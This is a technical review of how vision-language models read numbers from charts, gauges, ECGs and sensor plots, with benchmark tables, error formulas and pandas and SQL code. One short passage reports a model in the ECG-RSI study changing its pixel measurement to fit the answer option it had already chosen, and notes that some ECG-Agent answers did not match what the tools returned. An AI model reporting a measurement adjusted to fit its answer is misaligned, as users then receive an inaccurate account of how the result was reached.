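Often the image is the only remaining record of the data, as can happen with a figure in an old paper or a screenshot in an incident report. The only way to get a more accurate value is then to read the image more accurately. Researchers have tried training models to judge positions, giving them software that measures pixels, and letting them crop and enlarge the image.

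### Training a model to judge positions

He et al. trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages, on the theory that people learn how axes work before they read whole charts. In the first stage, each image showed a single mark and the model had to give its coordinates. On ordinary axes the answer was $(x, y)$. On circular axes it was the distance from the centre, the angle, and that angle as a percentage of a full circle, as in a pie chart. A program drew 40,000 of these images for each kind of axes. In the second stage, the model learned to write out full data tables from 50,000 synthetic charts. The training changed only the last four layers of the vision encoder, the adapter and a small set of weights added to the language part, which together make up about 1.7% of all parameters.

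The table shows the average error on ExChart-Bench (as a share of each chart's largest value) after each stage alone and after both.

| Training | All values | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 22.4% | 8.2% | 14.6% | 25.5% |
| Coordinates only | 11.2% | 21.9% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Tables only | 5.9% | 10.8% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
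| Both | 4.9% | 5.7% | 7.9% | 0.9% | 5.7% | 3.2% |

The drop from 16.0% to 4.9% overstates how much better the model got at reading values, because about half of the original error probably came from tables of the wrong shape. After training, the model produced such tables for less than 1% of charts. Judging by how often small and large tables failed, the error on tables of the right shape fell from roughly 8% to 4%.

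The case for teaching coordinates first is also weaker than it looks from the overall figures. The extra stage helped a lot on bar charts and a little on radar charts, but the model trained only on tables did better on line charts, scatter plots and pie charts. Without bar charts, the model trained only on tables had a lower average error, 4.0% against 4.6%. It is odd that the extra stage helped on bar charts but not on line charts, which use the same axes. Some of these differences may just be variation between training runs.

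Four fifths of the test charts are synthetic and come from the same program that made the training charts. He and colleagues don't give separate scores for real charts, so the improvement on a journal figure could be a good deal smaller.

### Rewarding a close answer

He and colleagues used the standard training objective, which treats digits like any other text. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the score for an answer can depend on how far off the number is. The model produces several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the better answers more likely.

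*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* uses this method to train ChartReasoner, another version of Qwen2.5-VL. The model first learned to imitate 68,500 worked examples of chart reading written by a larger model. It then practised on 3,400 questions that it could answer only some of the time. An answer with relative error $d$ earned the reward

$$R(d) = \begin{cases} \left(1 - \dfrac{d}{0.02}\right)^2 & \text{if } d < 0.02 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

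plus one point for keeping to the required format. Suppose the true value is 100 and the model answers 100, 101, 99 and 103 in four attempts. The rewards for accuracy are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.375. The training method subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. So the model learns to favour 100 and to avoid the other three, 103 most of all.

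This reward penalizes small errors heavily, although the paper describes it as gentle on them. Cutting an error from 1% to 0.5% adds 0.31 to the reward, while cutting it from 2% to 1.5% adds only 0.06. An answer that is 3% off earns as little as one that is 30% off. The incentive to be more precise is therefore strongest for answers that are already close, and there is none when every attempt misses by more than 2%.

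The following averages combine the paper's scores for each type of chart in CRBench.

| Model | Synthetic charts | Real charts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering directly | 67.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with written reasoning | 62.6% | 49.4% |
| ChartReasoner-7B, with written reasoning | 68.0% | 61.4% |

ChartReasoner answered about 16 more of 352 questions correctly on real charts than the original model did when answering directly, and it gained practically nothing on synthetic charts. The improvement looks much larger when both models write out their reasoning, but that is because written reasoning had made the original model worse, and training mostly undid that damage. The result is still a modest success, since people need to read real charts and the model now explains its answers.

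For gauges and rulers, the gap between synthetic and real images is much wider. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* describes training on 3,900 generated pictures of instruments, 100 for each of 39 designs. Getting both the value and the unit right earned 90% of the reward, and the rest depended on the format. The researchers also tried supervised training on the same pictures, teaching the model to imitate the correct answers with or without step-by-step explanations written by GPT-5.2.

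| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 10.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.7% | 35.2% |
| Imitating answers | 12.5% | 29.7% |
| Imitating explanations and answers | 8.8% | 21.7% |

Reinforcement learning added 24 points on new pictures of the same 39 designs but only 5 on photographs. That was enough for a small open model to match GPT-5. Training by imitation improved results on synthetic images but worsened them on real ones, presumably because the model learned habits that only work on generated pictures. The gains were largest for simple instruments, such as dials with one needle. Instruments that combine several displays remained difficult.

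The researchers also tried giving partial credit for near misses and saw little difference. ChartReasoner's developers don't compare their graded reward with an all-or-nothing one, so this result casts some doubt on how much the graded reward contributed.

### Measuring against the axis

A developer can have software measure the chart instead of improving the model's own ability to read it. Two unrelated systems from 2025, both named *ChartAgent*, do this. Researchers at J.P. Morgan released the first in October, and a group at Nankai University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences released the second in December. In both, a vision-language model selects which tools to run and turns the results into an answer.

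Suppose someone asks the J.P. Morgan system for the value of Peru on an unlabelled bar chart. A typical reading would go as follows.

1. GPT-4o, the underlying model, identifies the type of chart and notes that it has no printed values. (If the values were there, GPT-4o would simply answer.)
2. A text-recognition program reads the tick labels 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 and finds them at pixel rows 600, 500, 400, 300, 200 and 100.
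3. A segmentation program outlines the bars, and another tool picks the one above the label "Peru". Its top is at row 237.
4. A tool interpolates between the ticks. Row 237 is 63% of the way from 60 to 80, so the value is 60 + 0.63 × 20 = 72.6.
5. GPT-4o looks at a copy of the chart with the chosen bar marked. If the wrong bar is marked, it changes the settings or tries another tool.

The Nankai system replaces the fourth step with a straight line fitted through all the ticks. If tick $i$ has value $v_i$ and lies at row $p_i$, the line is $v = a + bp$, with

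$$b = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})(v_i - \bar{v})}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}, \qquad a = \bar{v} - b\,\bar{p}$$

where $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{v}$ are the averages. For the six ticks above, $b$ = −0.2 and $a$ = 120, so row 237 again gives 120 − 0.2 × 237 = 72.6. The slope also shows what a mistake would cost, since placing the top of the bar one pixel too high adds 0.2 to the answer. (On a logarithmic axis, the fit has to use the logarithms of the tick values.)

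One of the Nankai group's examples asks how many cars Hyundai sold. The system detected the axes and bars, drew a line from the top of Hyundai's bar to the value axis, and measured the bar at about 9.1 tick intervals. Each interval stands for 0.5, so the answer was 9.1 × 0.5 ≈ 4.55. The true value is 4.5, so the error was about a tenth of an interval.

Measurements like these depend on correct tick labels. Suppose the text-recognition program mistakes the 80 in the Peru chart for a 30. The fitted line becomes $v$ = 96.7 − 0.157$p$, and the reading for Peru drops from 72.6 to 59.4. Because the same line converts every position to a value, the mistake affects the whole chart. A bar that reaches 100 is now read as 81, and one with no height as 2.4. Only a bar whose top lies where the correct and incorrect lines cross, at about 11, is still read correctly.

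Interpolating between neighbouring ticks limits the error to values between 60 and 100, but makes it larger there. Peru would come out at 41.1. A misread label can also cause larger errors when a program uses only two ticks. If the ticks are 0 and 100 and the program reads the 100 as 10, every value comes out at a tenth of its true size.

Such mistakes are easy to catch, though. The ticks are evenly spaced on the image, so their values should rise in equal steps, and 0, 20, 40, 60, 30, 100 don't. The misread tick also lies farthest from the fitted line, and refitting without it restores 72.6. Neither check is possible when a model answers only "59.4".

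Measuring tools work with the same pixels as the model, so they can't recover detail that the plot never showed.

### How much measuring tools add

The J.P. Morgan researchers tested their system on ChartBench with a 5% tolerance. On charts without printed values, the system raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 36.2% to 60.8%, but the effect varied greatly between chart types. Qwen2-VL, an open model from 2024, had no tools.

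| Unlabelled chart | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with tools | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked horizontal bars | 10% | 82% | 17% |
| Horizontal box plots | 20% | 89% | 13% |
| Ring charts | 32% | 94% | 12% |
| Simple horizontal bars | 59% | 76% | 97% |
| Single lines | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| Filled radar charts | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Stacked 3D bars | 6% | 6% | 7% |

The tools helped most on charts that require measuring something other than a distance from the axis, such as one segment of a stacked bar or a share of a ring. Scores on radar charts and 3D bars didn't change, probably because the system passed those questions back to GPT-4o. On simple bars and lines, Qwen2-VL without tools did better than GPT-4o with them. Measuring software is precise only once it has found the right mark, and a good model may find that mark more reliably.

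Most of the system's remaining errors came from this step. Text recognition failed where labels overlapped other elements, legends covered the bars, and axis lines disrupted the segmentation. In a sample of 30 runs, GPT-4o detected a faulty tool result in half and fixed about 70% of those, which left 15% of the runs with an unsolved problem. On ChartX, where many charts have covered bars or three value axes, the tools raised accuracy on unlabelled charts by only 4.7 points, to 44.2%.

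The Nankai group had similar problems. Dotted patterns in a ring chart disrupted the segmentation, and a 3D bar chart gave wrong values because the tool treats every chart as flat. MeasureBench's developers also tested two older gauge-reading programs, which use specialised components to locate the pointer and scale. On photographs of dials, the programs read only 11.9% and 4.2% of the values correctly, because one component or another usually failed on unfamiliar images.

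Tools help a model less if it already reads charts well. The table shows results for numerical questions in ChartBench, including questions about charts with printed values.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (J.P. Morgan system) | 52.5% | 70.9% | 18.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (Nankai system) | 63.8% | 68.5% | 4.7 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Nankai system) | 71.5% | 73.3% | 1.8 points |

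The comparison is rough because the tools and possibly the selection of questions differ between the two systems. Still, the largest Qwen model did about as well without tools as GPT-4o did with them. J.P. Morgan's researchers report that their system beat GPT-5 alone by 10.5 points on a newly assembled set of charts, so tools still gave an advantage in late 2025.

The Nankai group also measured what each part of its system contributes, apparently on 300 questions. Accuracy was 78.6% for the full system and 75.4% without the tools, a difference of only about ten questions. The system chooses its next tool by estimating how much the result would reduce its uncertainty about the answer, minus a penalty for using the tool. With tool use limited to eight units per question, it made 6.1 calls on average. When the researchers lowered the limit to three, accuracy fell to 73.2%, lower than without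 tools. A measurement that stops halfway, for example after finding the bar but before reading the axis, may be less accurate than a plain estimate.

### Cropping and zooming

Many current models can crop and enlarge parts of an image by themselves. This helps them read small labels or separate crowded lines, but they still have to estimate the value visually.

The J.P. Morgan researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o that all worked step by step: one with no tools, one with general image tools such as cropping and zooming, and one with the chart tools. The version with chart tools scored 32.6 points higher than the one without tools and 30.0 points higher than the one with general tools, so the general tools added only 2.6 points. On numerical questions about unlabelled charts, the general tools added one point and the chart tools added 38.8.

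Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *OpenVisTool*, which gives models tools for cropping images, enhancing them and detecting structure. The table shows accuracy on the paper's chart questions.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | With tools, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 66.6% | |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.9% | 64.3% | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45.7% | 47.7% | 60.7% |
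| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.6% | 28.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.6% | 32.5% | 43.0% |

GPT-5.5 gained only 3.3 points, although the way the questions were chosen should favour tools. Xiang and colleagues had three other models answer each candidate question five times with tools and five times without, and kept the question if at least one model got two or more extra answers right with tools.

This filter also keeps some questions for which tools make no difference. If each model gets a question right half the time with or without tools, each has about a 17% chance of showing a gain of two or more correct answers by luck. With three models, the question then has a 43% chance of being kept. The small gain for GPT-5.5 may partly reflect such questions. On the test's visual search questions, which involve finding small details in pictures, tools raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 27.7% to 46.2%, so zooming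 in seems to help this model find things much more than it helps with charts.

GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and a third of its answers were wrong even with tools. But the questions were unusually hard and tested more than reading values, so the score is weak evidence of how often the model would misread an ordinary bar.

A model can also use tools badly. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by six points when it was given tools, then rose well above its original level after training. To make the training data, Xiang and colleagues had a larger model solve problems with tools. They kept a solution only if its answer was correct and seeing the tool results raised the 9B model's own success rate by at least 25 percentage points. The second condition removes solutions in which the larger model cropped the image but would have answered correctly anyway, because a model that imitates them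 learns to call tools without learning when they are useful.

### Letting people check the marks

With digitising programs such as WebPlotDigitizer, a person calibrates the axes and clicks on every mark, as EpiCurveBench's annotators did. The program fits the same kind of line as before, but a person has read the tick labels, and small clicking errors barely change the values. If the user calibrates the Peru chart at 0 and 100 and clicks one pixel above the upper tick, the reading changes from 72.6 to 72.5.

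Measuring tools take a lot of manual work. He and colleagues describe a researcher who needs the numbers from several stacked bar charts. The researcher has to click on every segment and then, because the program returns the height of the whole stack for the upper segments, subtract the parts below. For epidemic curves, though, manual readings are more accurate than a model's, since EpiCurveBench's annotators agreed with each other far better than the best model agreed with the reference data.

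A model can mark the data points for a person to check. In a prototype by He and colleagues, the user calibrates the axes, and the program then draws the trained model's values on the chart as movable markers. A wrong value would look normal in a table, but on the chart its marker misses the bar or line, and the user drags it into place.

Twelve people from a university, aged 21 to 27, used the prototype on 24 real charts. They took an average of 31.4 seconds for a chart with 6 data points and 32.9 seconds for one with 15. This small difference fits the participants' remark that calibration took up most of the time. They rated their satisfaction with the corrected data at 4.9 out of 5 and the accuracy of the model's original values at 3.7.

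How much time the model saves is less certain, because nobody in the study digitised the same charts by hand for comparison. The study instead cites published times for ChartSense, an older semi-automatic program, whose users needed about 57.5 seconds for line charts with nine points. Users of the new prototype needed 36.3 seconds for line charts with fifteen points, but they were different people working on different charts.

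The study also did not test whether people notice errors when they work alone. An experimenter checked each chart and let participants move on only when every marker was accurate to the pixel. Someone working alone, tired after checking many figures, can easily miss a marker that is two or three pixels off.

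## Measurement, thresholds and timestamps: when to compute from the numbers

Training, cropping and measuring tools reduce the reading error but never eliminate it. An error of two units can be harmless in one answer and reverse another, and basic probability shows which answers are at risk.

We can reuse the week plot from the earlier resolution example, which has one sensor reading per minute on an axis from 0 to 100. Suppose the week runs from Monday 23 to Sunday 29 March 2026.

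### Threshold judgements

Suppose a model's reading errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $s$, and the true value lies a distance $m$ from the limit. The verdict is wrong if the error carries the reading across the limit, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. If $s$ is 2 units, or 2% of the axis, the formula gives these results for a limit of 70.

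| True value | Margin | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 1 unit | 31% |
| 72 | 2 units | 16% |
| 74 | 4 units | 2% |
| 76 | 6 units | 0.1% |

A spread of 2% is fairly optimistic for the models tested in 2025. On the unlabelled line charts of ExChart-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 4.4% of the largest value, or a standard deviation of about 5.5% if the errors follow a bell curve. With that spread, the model would misjudge a value of 74 about 23% of the time.

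The user knows only the reading, not the true value. The same formula works with the distance between the reading and the limit, provided all nearby values were about equally likely before the reading. If a sensor hardly ever exceeds 70, a reading of 71 is more likely to be wrong than the table suggests.

A model is more likely to make a mistake when a question covers a whole series. If 20 readings lie 4 units below the limit and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37%.

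Drawing the limit on the plot lets the model see which side of the line a point is on without using the tick labels. The only remaining error comes from locating the point and the line. If that error has a spread of half a unit (3.5 pixels), the chance of misjudging a value of 71 falls from 31% to 2%.

Errors can also be biased, meaning that a model tends to read too high or too low. With an average error of $b$, the chance of a wrong verdict is

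$$\Phi\left(-\frac{m+b}{s}\right) \text{ above the limit and } \Phi\left(-\frac{m-b}{s}\right) \text{ below it.}$$

If a model reads 2 units too low on average and $s$ is still 2, it misses 69% of values 1 unit over the limit but raises a false alarm for only 7% of values 1 unit under it. A test with mostly normal values could therefore make this model look excellent.

Asking a model the same question several times won't reveal a bias. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, showed 13 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to five models, five times each. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most consistent answers to the multiple-choice questions but the fewest correct ones, 52.3%. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 often changed its answers but scored highest, at 64.9%. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 75.6%.

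One of those questions was a threshold judgement, whether the main spike of each heartbeat (the QRS complex) was wider than 120 milliseconds. ChatGPT-5.3 got 90.8% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.7%, slightly better than the 84.6% that always answering "narrow" would score. But only two of the 13 recordings had wide spikes, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models detect them.

Anyone who has the stored readings can skip all this. In Python, with the pandas library, the code is:

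```python
import pandas as pd

data = pd.read_csv("sensor_a.csv", parse_dates=["time"], index_col="time")
readings = data["value"]

(readings > 70).any()   # did any reading exceed 70?
(readings > 70).sum()   # how many minutes were above 70?
```

As the resolution example showed, the plot can't supply the second result. A database query gives the same count:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM readings
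WHERE sensor = 'A' AND value > 70
  AND time >= '2026-03-23' AND time < '2026-03-30';
```

### Measurements that combine several readings

For a single value, the expected error is simply $s$. Many questions need several readings, though, and the errors then combine. If an answer $f$ depends on readings $v_1, \dots, v_n$ with independent errors, its own error has a spread of about

$$\sigma_f \approx s\,\sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_1}\right)^2 + \dots + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_n}\right)^2}$$

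The table applies this to four common questions, again with $s$ = 2 units.

| Answer | Spread of its error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average of $n$ values | $s/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.6 units for ten values |
| Difference between two values | $\sqrt{2}\,s$ | 2.8 units |
| Slope over a time $\Delta t$ | $\sqrt{2}\,s/\Delta t$ | 2.8 units per hour over one hour, 0.12 over a day |
| Percentage drop from $v_1$ to $v_2$ | $(s/v_1)\sqrt{1+(v_2/v_1)^2}$ | 2.1 percentage points from 100 to 28, 8.3 points from 25 to 7 |

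Averaging reduces random errors but not a bias. A misplaced zero point cancels out in differences and slopes, but it distorts percentages.

Slopes are especially risky to read over short periods. If the sensor rises by 2 units per hour, a model that reads two points an hour apart could easily report a fall. Two points a day apart would give a fairly accurate slope, if the rise lasts that long.

One alert rule in *KairosVL* (Si, Pei and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a metric has fallen by more than 70% and whether similar drops have occurred at most twice in the previous eight hours. A fall from 100 to 28 is a drop of 72%, but a model with $s$ = 2 would wrongly put it below 70% about 17% of the time. For a fall from 25 to 7, also a drop of 72%, the chance of a mistake rises to about 40% because the values are lower on the axis.

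Si and colleagues collected about 100 such decisions from real monitoring systems, in three scenarios. Models saw plots of the metrics and a written rule, and chose between two answers, so guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o scored 83%, 65% and 77% in the three scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79%, 63% and 49%. KairosVL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained first on basic features of time series and then on reasoning about them, scored 89%, 70% and 73%. On the rule about the 70% drop, the untrained Qwen model misjudged the size of the drop. After training on the reasoning tasks alone, it made the right decision but misjudged the other condition, so the correct answer was partly luck.

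Widths are also differences, measured along the horizontal axis. *ECG-RSI* (2026) reproduces a model's reasoning about the PR interval, the time between two waves in a heartbeat. The model placed the waves at pixels 390 and 455, which are 65 pixels apart. At its assumed scale of 7.7 pixels per millimetre and 25 millimetres per second, that is 337 milliseconds. It eventually chose the answer option of 298 milliseconds, or about 57 pixels. An error of 4 pixels at each end would explain the difference.

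The model then changed its estimate to 60 pixels and called that about 300 milliseconds, although 60 pixels at the same scale is 312. It seems to have adjusted the measurement to fit the option. Its diagnosis of a prolonged interval didn't depend on this, because all these values are far above the usual limit of 200 milliseconds.

In the study by Stelling and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.3 came closest on heart rate, with an average error of 14.8 beats per minute, while xAI's Grok 4.1 was off by 46.7. A person who counts the beats in a ten-second strip and multiplies by six is off by only 6 beats per minute for each beat missed.

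With the stored readings, the week's measurements take one line each:

```python
import numpy as np

morning = readings["2026-03-25 06:00":"2026-03-25 11:59"]

morning.mean()                          # average
morning.iloc[-1] - morning.iloc[0]      # change from first to last reading
hours = (morning.index - morning.index[0]).total_seconds() / 3600
np.polyfit(hours, morning, 1)[0]        # slope in units per hour
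```

The last line fits a straight line through all 360 readings, so it depends much less on the two at the ends.

### Naming the right moment

Naming the right sample in a plot takes much more precision than finding the right region. Suppose the model recognises a spike and places it with a standard error of 3 pixels, which is about 30 minutes on the week plot. Its answer will be within an hour of the correct time in about 95% of cases, but will be the correct minute in only about 1%. Even a perfect reader of the plot can only narrow the time down to one pixel column, which contains ten readings.

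The time at which a series crosses a limit has another source of error. If the series rises at a rate of $g$ units per hour, misjudging its height by $s$ moves the apparent crossing by $s/g$ hours. With independent errors, the total spread is

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \left(\frac{s}{g}\right)^2}$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the error in horizontal position. For a sudden jump, $g$ is huge and only the horizontal error matters. For a slow drift of 2 units per hour, a height error of 2 units moves the crossing by an hour.

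The time of a peak can be even harder to read because a smooth curve is almost flat at the top. For example, a daily cycle that swings 10 units above and below its average stays within one pixel of its maximum for about 39 minutes on either side of the peak, so the peak could be anywhere in a window of more than an hour.

A reader can measure the length of a repeating cycle more precisely across several cycles than across one. Si and colleagues mention a model that mistook a 24-hour traffic cycle for a 20-hour one. Measuring from the first daily peak of a week to the seventh and dividing by six gives the cycle length with one sixth of the error of measuring a single cycle.

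Exact times come directly from the stored data:

```python
readings.idxmax()                       # time of the highest reading

above = readings > 70
above[above].index[0]                   # first reading above 70

held = above.astype(int).rolling(5).sum() == 5
held[held].index[0] - pd.Timedelta(minutes=4)

# start of the first five readings

# in a row above 70
```

A plot is still useful here. If a model can detect something unusual on Wednesday morning, the code only has to search those hours. The model can be an hour off and the final answer will still be exact, as long as the search window includes the event.

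### What a correct calculation can still get wrong

The code above can compute exactly and still answer the wrong question. If the file has columns for sensors on two machines, choosing the wrong column gives a precise answer about the wrong machine. If the limit is 70 °C but the readings are in Fahrenheit, the code flags every reading above 70 °F, which is about 21 °C.

Times are also easy to confuse, because many databases store them in UTC while dashboards often show local time. Berlin was one hour ahead of UTC from Monday to Saturday of the example week, and two hours ahead after the clocks went forward on Sunday.

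The definition of an event can matter more than any of this. Suppose the sensor reads 71 for one minute at 03:12 and then stays above 70 from 09:40. Code that finds the first reading above 70 returns 03:12, and code that finds the first five in a row returns 09:40. Both are correct for their definitions, and the plot might help someone decide which definition they meant.

Some tools also return only part of the data. In the TS-Skill test, GPT-5.4 could use a tool to request all values in an interval, but Wang and colleagues designed it to return an evenly spaced sample if there were too many. If a tool returned 504 of the week's 10,080 readings, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of including a one-minute spike.

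Sensor noise is a more fundamental problem. Suppose the true temperature is constant at 68 and the sensor adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of readings will then exceed 70, and the code will count about 230 minutes above 70 even though the temperature never reached it. The threshold formula applies here too, with the sensor's error in place of the model's. Averaging over ten minutes before comparing (`readings.rolling("10min").mean() > 70`) removes nearly all of these false alarms if the noise is independent from one minute to the next.

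Averaging doesn't remove a sensor's bias. *HEART-Watch* (2025) compared PR intervals that software measured from a smartwatch with those from a chest recorder. The watch's intervals were on average 10 milliseconds too long when people were sitting and 18 when they were walking.

Even with good data and correct code, a model still has to interpret the results. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, gave Qwen3.7-Plus the stored metrics from 375 failures in three online applications, each made up of many small services. The model saw no plots and had to name the service that caused each failure. When it could write and run its own Python code, its first choice was right 85.4% of the time. With six ready-made diagnostic tools instead, it was right 82.8% of the time and took less than half as long. In some cases, the tools recommended the right service, but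 the model looked at more evidence and chose a different one.

*TraceBench* (2026), by Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, measured how much background knowledge matters. Agents (models that can carry out many steps with tools) received noisy recordings from simulated mechanical systems, such as a bouncing ball, and had to identify which physical property had changed. GPT-5.5 was right 83% of the time when it had a description of the system and the names of the columns, but only 51% without them. With the descriptions and a quarter of the noise, it was right 93% of the time.

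Bendinelli and colleagues also asked for a reusable program instead of direct answers. GPT-5.5's programs correctly classified 85% of the low-noise recordings that the model could see while writing the code, but only 67% of new ones. The programs ran as written, but their rules fitted the examples too closely.

### Systems that divide the work

Several systems combine plots with calculations, because plots show shapes well and calculations give exact values. *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (He, Alnegheimish and Reimherr, 2025) presents one of them, VLM4TS, which finds anomalies in two stages.

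The screening stage draws overlapping windows of the series as small plots, with exactly one pixel column per time step. A vision encoder turns each plot into vectors, and the software flags the parts that look least like the rest of the series. It can convert their positions back to times because each column corresponds to one step. In the review stage, GPT-4o receives a plot of the whole series and the list of flagged intervals. It confirms or rejects each one and can add others.

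The table shows F1 scores on three groups of datasets, this time on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | NAB (web and cloud data) | NASA (spacecraft) | Yahoo (web traffic, mostly synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 0.555 | 0.635 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4o alone, with the whole plot | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.292 |
| Both stages | 0.649 | 0.696 | 0.651 |

VLM4TS averaged 0.659 across all 11 datasets, while the best conventional method, a neural network that forecasts the next values, averaged 0.529. GPT-4o did much worse without the screening stage. In one spacecraft recording, it found the anomaly from the whole plot but misplaced its boundaries, and in another it missed the anomaly.

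VLM4TS scored lower than conventional methods on two of the Yahoo datasets (0.497 against 0.711, and 0.474 against 0.614). The paper attributes this to the number of anomalies, since these series contain eight or nine each and the method assumes anomalies are rare. Another possible reason is that nearly all of these anomalies (1,768 of 1,774) are single points, which models also detected poorly from plots in VisualTimeAnomaly.

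The scores measure how well a method finds the right region more than how well it identifies the exact sample, because an alarm counts as correct if it overlaps a real anomaly at all. They are also somewhat inflated for every method that produces continuous anomaly scores, since the researchers report the best result from several alarm thresholds.

Xu and colleagues divide the work differently in TSAD-Agents. A model first judges whether the series is likely to contain single abnormal points or longer abnormal stretches. The system uses isolation forest to find single points and gives Gemini a plot to find stretches. A final step reviews the result and can narrow or widen it. The F1 scores here run from 0 to 100.

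| Method | Single points | Stretches | Single points, data missing | Stretches, data missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 62.1 | 19.7 | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Gemini alone | 3.5 | 32.9 | 2.4 | 30.8 |
| TSAD-Agents | 65.4 | 38.6 | 29.0 | 36.5 |

On single points, almost all of the improvement over Gemini comes from giving the task to the isolation forest algorithm. Compared with the algorithm alone, adding the review step raises the share of alarms that are real from 44% to 55%, but lowers the share of anomalies found from 98% to 82%. Where a missed fault has serious consequences, the algorithm alone may be the better choice. Xu and colleagues derived and tested the routing rule on the same benchmark, so the advantage could be smaller on other data.

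T-SMART (Delgado, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about time series by having Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite choose the kind of calculation and fixed programs carry it out. The model consults a plot only when the statistics look doubtful. Calculating this way raised accuracy by 31.7 percentage points over having the model reason directly from serialised data, while the plots added much less. The result applies only to questions that the programs cover. Delgado and colleagues limit plots because seeing one can lead the model to report a pattern that the statistics reject. However, their rule for doubtful statistics is loose and called for a plot in 76% of the multiple-choice questions.

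*AION* (2026) reverses the order. Its agent first looks at a plot for drifts, peaks or missing values, and then decides which analysis to run. No one has compared the two orders directly. Looking first seems sensible when the user doesn't yet know what to ask, and calculating first when the question is already precise.

Agents may not combine charts and numbers well when the choice is theirs. In TraceBench, GPT-5.5 looked at less than one plot per task on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew several but looked at none. Both worked mainly from printed numbers, with thousands per task. *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (2026) found that chart-only and text-only agents scored about the same overall. The chart-only agents did better on changes over time, patterns and anomalies, but agents that could choose often failed to switch to charts for these questions.

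### Dashboards and medical traces

A dashboard usually has a database behind it, but an agent that works from screenshots can't use it directly. *DashAct* (2026) tested such agents on 142 real dashboards, most of them from the website Tableau Public. The agents had persistent trouble choosing the next action and locating exactly where to click. An agent that clicks the wrong filter can read the resulting chart perfectly and still give a wrong answer. Exporting the data or querying the database avoids both problems.

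Charts on web pages often contain their own data, because libraries such as Plotly draw each chart from a text file that lists the exact values. *Beyond Pixels* (Lu, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that let a model read this file, zoom in and hide individual lines. With all the tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 81% of 6,706 yes-or-no questions correctly. That figure understates what the tools could do on a live web page, because in the test the model first had to recreate each chart from an image and could then query only its own copy, which contained estimated values.

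The gain from using the stored signal looks large for heart recordings. In *ECG-Agent*, Chung, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to call a signal-processing program when a user asked for a measurement and a separate classifier for diagnoses. On full 12-lead recordings, the models' answers scored 3.4 to 3.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and at most 2.5 for two models built for ECGs. The 1-billion-parameter version did almost as well as the 32-billion one, since the programs did the measuring.

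Part of this lead may come from training on similar conversations, which the other models didn't have. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring, and its accuracy scores agreed fairly well with a person's. Between 6% and 15% of the agents' answers also failed to match what the tools had returned, depending on the version and the type of recording, so a user who needs the exact interval should check the program's output as well as the model's sentence about it.

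### Choosing between the plot and the numbers

Three questions are enough to choose a method in most cases.

1. **Do the source data exist?** They may be in a database, a spreadsheet published with the paper or the file behind an interactive chart. It is worth checking before trying to read an image more precisely.
2. **Is the expected reading error small enough for the answer?** To estimate it, draw about 30 values you know in the same style as the real chart and send the images to the model in the same way. The average error gives the bias $b$, and the standard deviation gives $s$ to within about 13%. After correcting for bias, about 95% of single readings should be within $2s$ of the true value. For a threshold, a reading $2.3s$ from the limit leaves a 1% chance of a wrong verdict, and one $3.1s$ away leaves 0.1%. For differences, slopes and times, use the spreads derived above in place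 of $s$.
3. **Does the question concern a shape or a value?** "Is there a daily cycle?" is about shape. "When was the highest reading?" is about a value, even though the answer is a time.

| Question | Source data exist | Only the image exists |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Show the model a plot, and confirm important findings with a calculation | Show the model the image |
| Value, and the reading error is small enough | Calculate, or use the plot for a quick estimate | Read the value from the image and state the likely error |
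| Value, and the reading error is too large | Calculate | Calibrate the axes and mark the points by hand, or give a range |

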